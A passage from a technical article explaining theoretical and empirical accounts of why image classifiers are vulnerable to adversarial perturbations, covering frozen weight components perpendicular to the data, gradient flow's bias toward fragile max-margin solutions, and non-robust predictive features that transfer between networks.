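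A large gradient alone doesn't prove that a small step changes the label. To prove this, Melamed and colleagues construct a single direction along which the label of every input in $P$ can be changed. They multiply each $w_i^\perp$ by the sign of its output weight and add the results. This sum is the part of Bubeck and colleagues' universal direction that training leaves unchanged. The proof by Melamed and colleagues requires $\ell$ to be at least $32(m-1)\ln(m^2d)$, which allows at most eight hidden neurons when $d$ = 3,072. They call this a limitation of the technique, and the results for wide random networks suggest that they are right, since a step perpendicular to the data interacts with the same kind of random weights.

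Smaller initial weights increase this distance. In the example, halving them halves the perpendicular gradient and doubles the distance to 15, provided that training still reaches an output of 5. Dividing them by ten would increase the first-order distance to 73, which is more than the length of the image. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, has the same effect more gradually. Each training step multiplies $w_i^\perp$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, shrinking $w_i^\perp$ tenfold takes about 46,000 steps. Weight decay also shrinks the components inside $P$, but the gradient of the loss keeps restoring them.

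Melamed and colleagues tested smaller initial weights on three-layer networks, using MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data subspace both needed longer perturbations than with larger initial weights. Attacks confined to the subspace needed almost the same length, so the random initial weights don't explain the distance in those directions.

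Real images don't lie exactly in a small subspace. In CIFAR-10, the other 2,856 directions share 5% of the variance, so the average variance along one of them is about 250 times smaller than along a main direction. Training moves the weights slowly along these directions, and the network can learn something useful from them. The mechanism also fits fully connected first layers better than convolutional ones, because small image patches almost certainly vary at least a little in every direction, so no part of a convolutional filter is exactly frozen. Optimisers that rescale each coordinate separately, such as Adam, can move weights out of the data subspace too.

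### A preference for fragile solutions

Within the data subspace, training can adjust the weights freely and could in principle produce robust ones. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows that it does not do so for some datasets.

They study two-layer ReLU networks with biases, trained by gradient flow on the weights with the logistic or exponential loss. The argument starts from a known result about where such training ends. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example has the correct label, the weights grow without limit, but their direction converges. It converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum (the KKT conditions) of the problem

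$$\text{minimise } \|\theta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every training example},$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights and biases. In a linear classifier without a bias, the smallest weights that satisfy these constraints also give the largest distance from the boundary to the nearest example. In a two-layer network, small weights and a distant boundary can conflict.

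In an example by Vardi and colleagues, $d$ training examples of length $\sqrt d$ lie along different coordinate axes, and half have one label and half have the other. One network has a neuron for each example $x_j$, with weights $2x_j/d$ and a bias of −1. The bias keeps the neuron off unless the input is near that example. The boundary is then half an input length from every example, or 27.7 at $d$ = 3,072.

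Another network uses weights $x_j/d$ and no biases. It gives the same outputs of +1 and −1 on the examples, but each example sits exactly at the threshold of all the other neurons. Moving an example slightly toward every example of the opposite class switches on $d/2$ neurons at once, and the output reaches zero at a distance of $\sqrt2$, which is 2.6% of the input's length at $d$ = 3,072. Yet the second network is the better solution of the minimisation problem, because when the two layers of each network are rescaled to minimise $\|\theta\|_2^2$, its value is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Most of that difference comes from having no biases.

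The general theorem concerns $n$ training examples of length $\sqrt d$. Let $p$ be the largest absolute inner product between any two of them. The conditions are that each class has at least a fixed fraction $c$ of the examples and that

$$n \le \frac{d+1}{3(p+1)} .$$

Every network that satisfies the KKT conditions is then vulnerable to a single perturbation $z$, a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$ with length at most of order $\sqrt{d/(c^2n)}$. Subtracting $z$ from any positive example or adding it to any negative one changes the label. The theorem holds for any width and any initialisation from which training reaches a low enough loss.

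Robust networks exist for the same data. If the inner product of every two different examples is at most $d/2$ in absolute value, some network with one neuron per example has a decision boundary at least $\sqrt d/8$ from all of them.

The proof uses the fact that every weight vector at a KKT point is a combination of training examples. Each example's coefficient has the same sign as its label if the neuron's output weight is positive, and the opposite sign if the output weight is negative. Since the examples are nearly perpendicular, moving against $\sum_i y_i x_i$ lowers the input of every neuron with a positive output weight and raises the input of every neuron with a negative one. The first part of the movement brings all the neurons with negative output weights up to their thresholds, and the rest pulls the output below zero.

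The resulting distance scales differently than in random networks. Relative to the length of an input, it is of order $1/\sqrt n$ when the classes are balanced, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Dimension matters only because it limits how many nearly perpendicular examples there can be. With exactly perpendicular examples, $n$ can be about $d/3$, and the relative distance is then of order $1/\sqrt d$. With random examples, the condition allows only about $\sqrt d$ of them, up to a logarithmic factor, and the relative distance is of order $d^{-1/4}$. For perpendicular examples, the best linear classifier achieves a distance of the same order, so gradient flow gains at most a constant factor over it, although the network could do much better.

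The condition on $n$ is restrictive. At $d$ = 3,072 it allows 1,024 perpendicular examples but only about eight random ones, and a relative distance of order $1/\sqrt8$ is not small. Photographs have much larger inner products than random vectors, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. A corollary requires the conditions only for examples whose output is exactly +1 or −1 after rescaling, but it guarantees perturbations only for those.

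In experiments, the effect held well beyond the cases the theorem covers. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to $d^{1.5}$ random points with random labels, for $d$ between 100 and 1,000. At least 92% of the points had outputs within 10% of the smallest correct output, and moving these points along one shared direction, by a distance far below $\sqrt d$, changed all their labels. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, the networks were trained to a loss below $10^{-30}$, far lower than in ordinary practice, and the labels had no pattern to learn. The theorem also covers only training examples, though Vardi and colleagues expect robustness on test data to be even harder to achieve.

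This mechanism and the previous one depend differently on training time. The components perpendicular to the data stay fixed while the rest of the weights grow without limit, so they stop mattering after infinite training. But the outputs grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the training time. Raising them from 5 to 10 takes roughly 150 times as long, so a network trained for an ordinary length of time can keep both weaknesses. Smaller initial weights reduce only the weakness caused by the perpendicular components, because the theorem of Vardi and colleagues doesn't depend on the initialisation.

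Gradient flow's tendency to reach fragile solutions depends partly on the data, and other kinds of data can lead it to a robust one. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2025 paper called *Gradient flow provably learns robust classifiers for orthonormal GMMs*. A GMM is a Gaussian mixture model, in which the data form clusters. Here the cluster centres are perpendicular vectors of equal length.

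### Predictive features and transfer between networks

Perturbations that depend on the data can also carry information about the classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial perturbations do. It defines a feature as any function of the input, and calls it useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is non-robust if small perturbations can destroy or reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including patterns that people can't see.

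To test this, they used a trained network to perturb each training image slightly toward another class, then relabelled the image with that class, so that the labels looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and measured its accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
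| Perturbed toward a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed toward a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. In the last row, the visible content of every image points consistently to the wrong class, so a network that relied on it would do worse than chance on the test set. So the perturbations must contain patterns that also predict the correct class in ordinary photographs.

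A perturbation based on leftover random weights would fail this test. If the first network's weakness lay entirely in directions perpendicular to the data, the new network could learn to associate those directions with the new labels, but this would not help it classify ordinary test images, which have no component along them. The new network's 43.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, therefore rules out leftover randomness as the whole explanation.

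Random weights also don't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. An adversarial example made for one trained network often fools another with different initial weights or a different architecture, but perturbations built for one random network don't transfer to another.

Explanations based on the training data predict that adversarial examples will transfer between networks. The vector $z$ of Vardi and colleagues depends only on the training examples, so the same direction works for every two-layer network that gradient flow could reach. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to shared non-robust features. They used a ResNet-50 to make the relabelled images in the last row of the table, then trained five architectures on them. The better an architecture did on ordinary test images after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally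 trained network of that architecture.

They also changed the data so that ordinary training would produce a more robust network. Using an adversarially trained network, they built images that kept the features this network used and made other features uninformative. Standard training on these images gave good accuracy on ordinary test images and substantial robustness to attack. The input dimension was the same and training still started from random weights, so neither factor alone can explain why a network trained on the original images is fragile.

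None of this contradicts the linearity hypothesis, because, as Montanari and Wu point out, non-robust features do not by themselves rule out approximate linearity. A simple case of the Gaussian model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse produces the same scaling as random weights. In this case, each of 3,072 coordinates has mean +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation one. A single coordinate gives almost no information about the class, but the sum of all of them identifies it with 95% accuracy, which is the best any classifier can do. The boundary of this classifier is typically about 1.7 from an input, or 3% of the input's length.

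If $d$ grows while the classes stay equally hard to tell apart, the distance remains 1.7 and the relative distance falls as $1/\sqrt d$. Yet the weights are entirely learned, and two networks that learn them from different samples will share their adversarial examples. So a $1/\sqrt d$ law measured in trained networks is not evidence that their random initial weights cause it.

Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that non-robust features explain every adversarial example. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that don't transfer to other networks and can't be used to train a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls adversarial examples that don't directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights. Perturbations perpendicular to the data fit this description, because their direction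 comes from one network's initial weights and doesn't correspond to any variation in the images.
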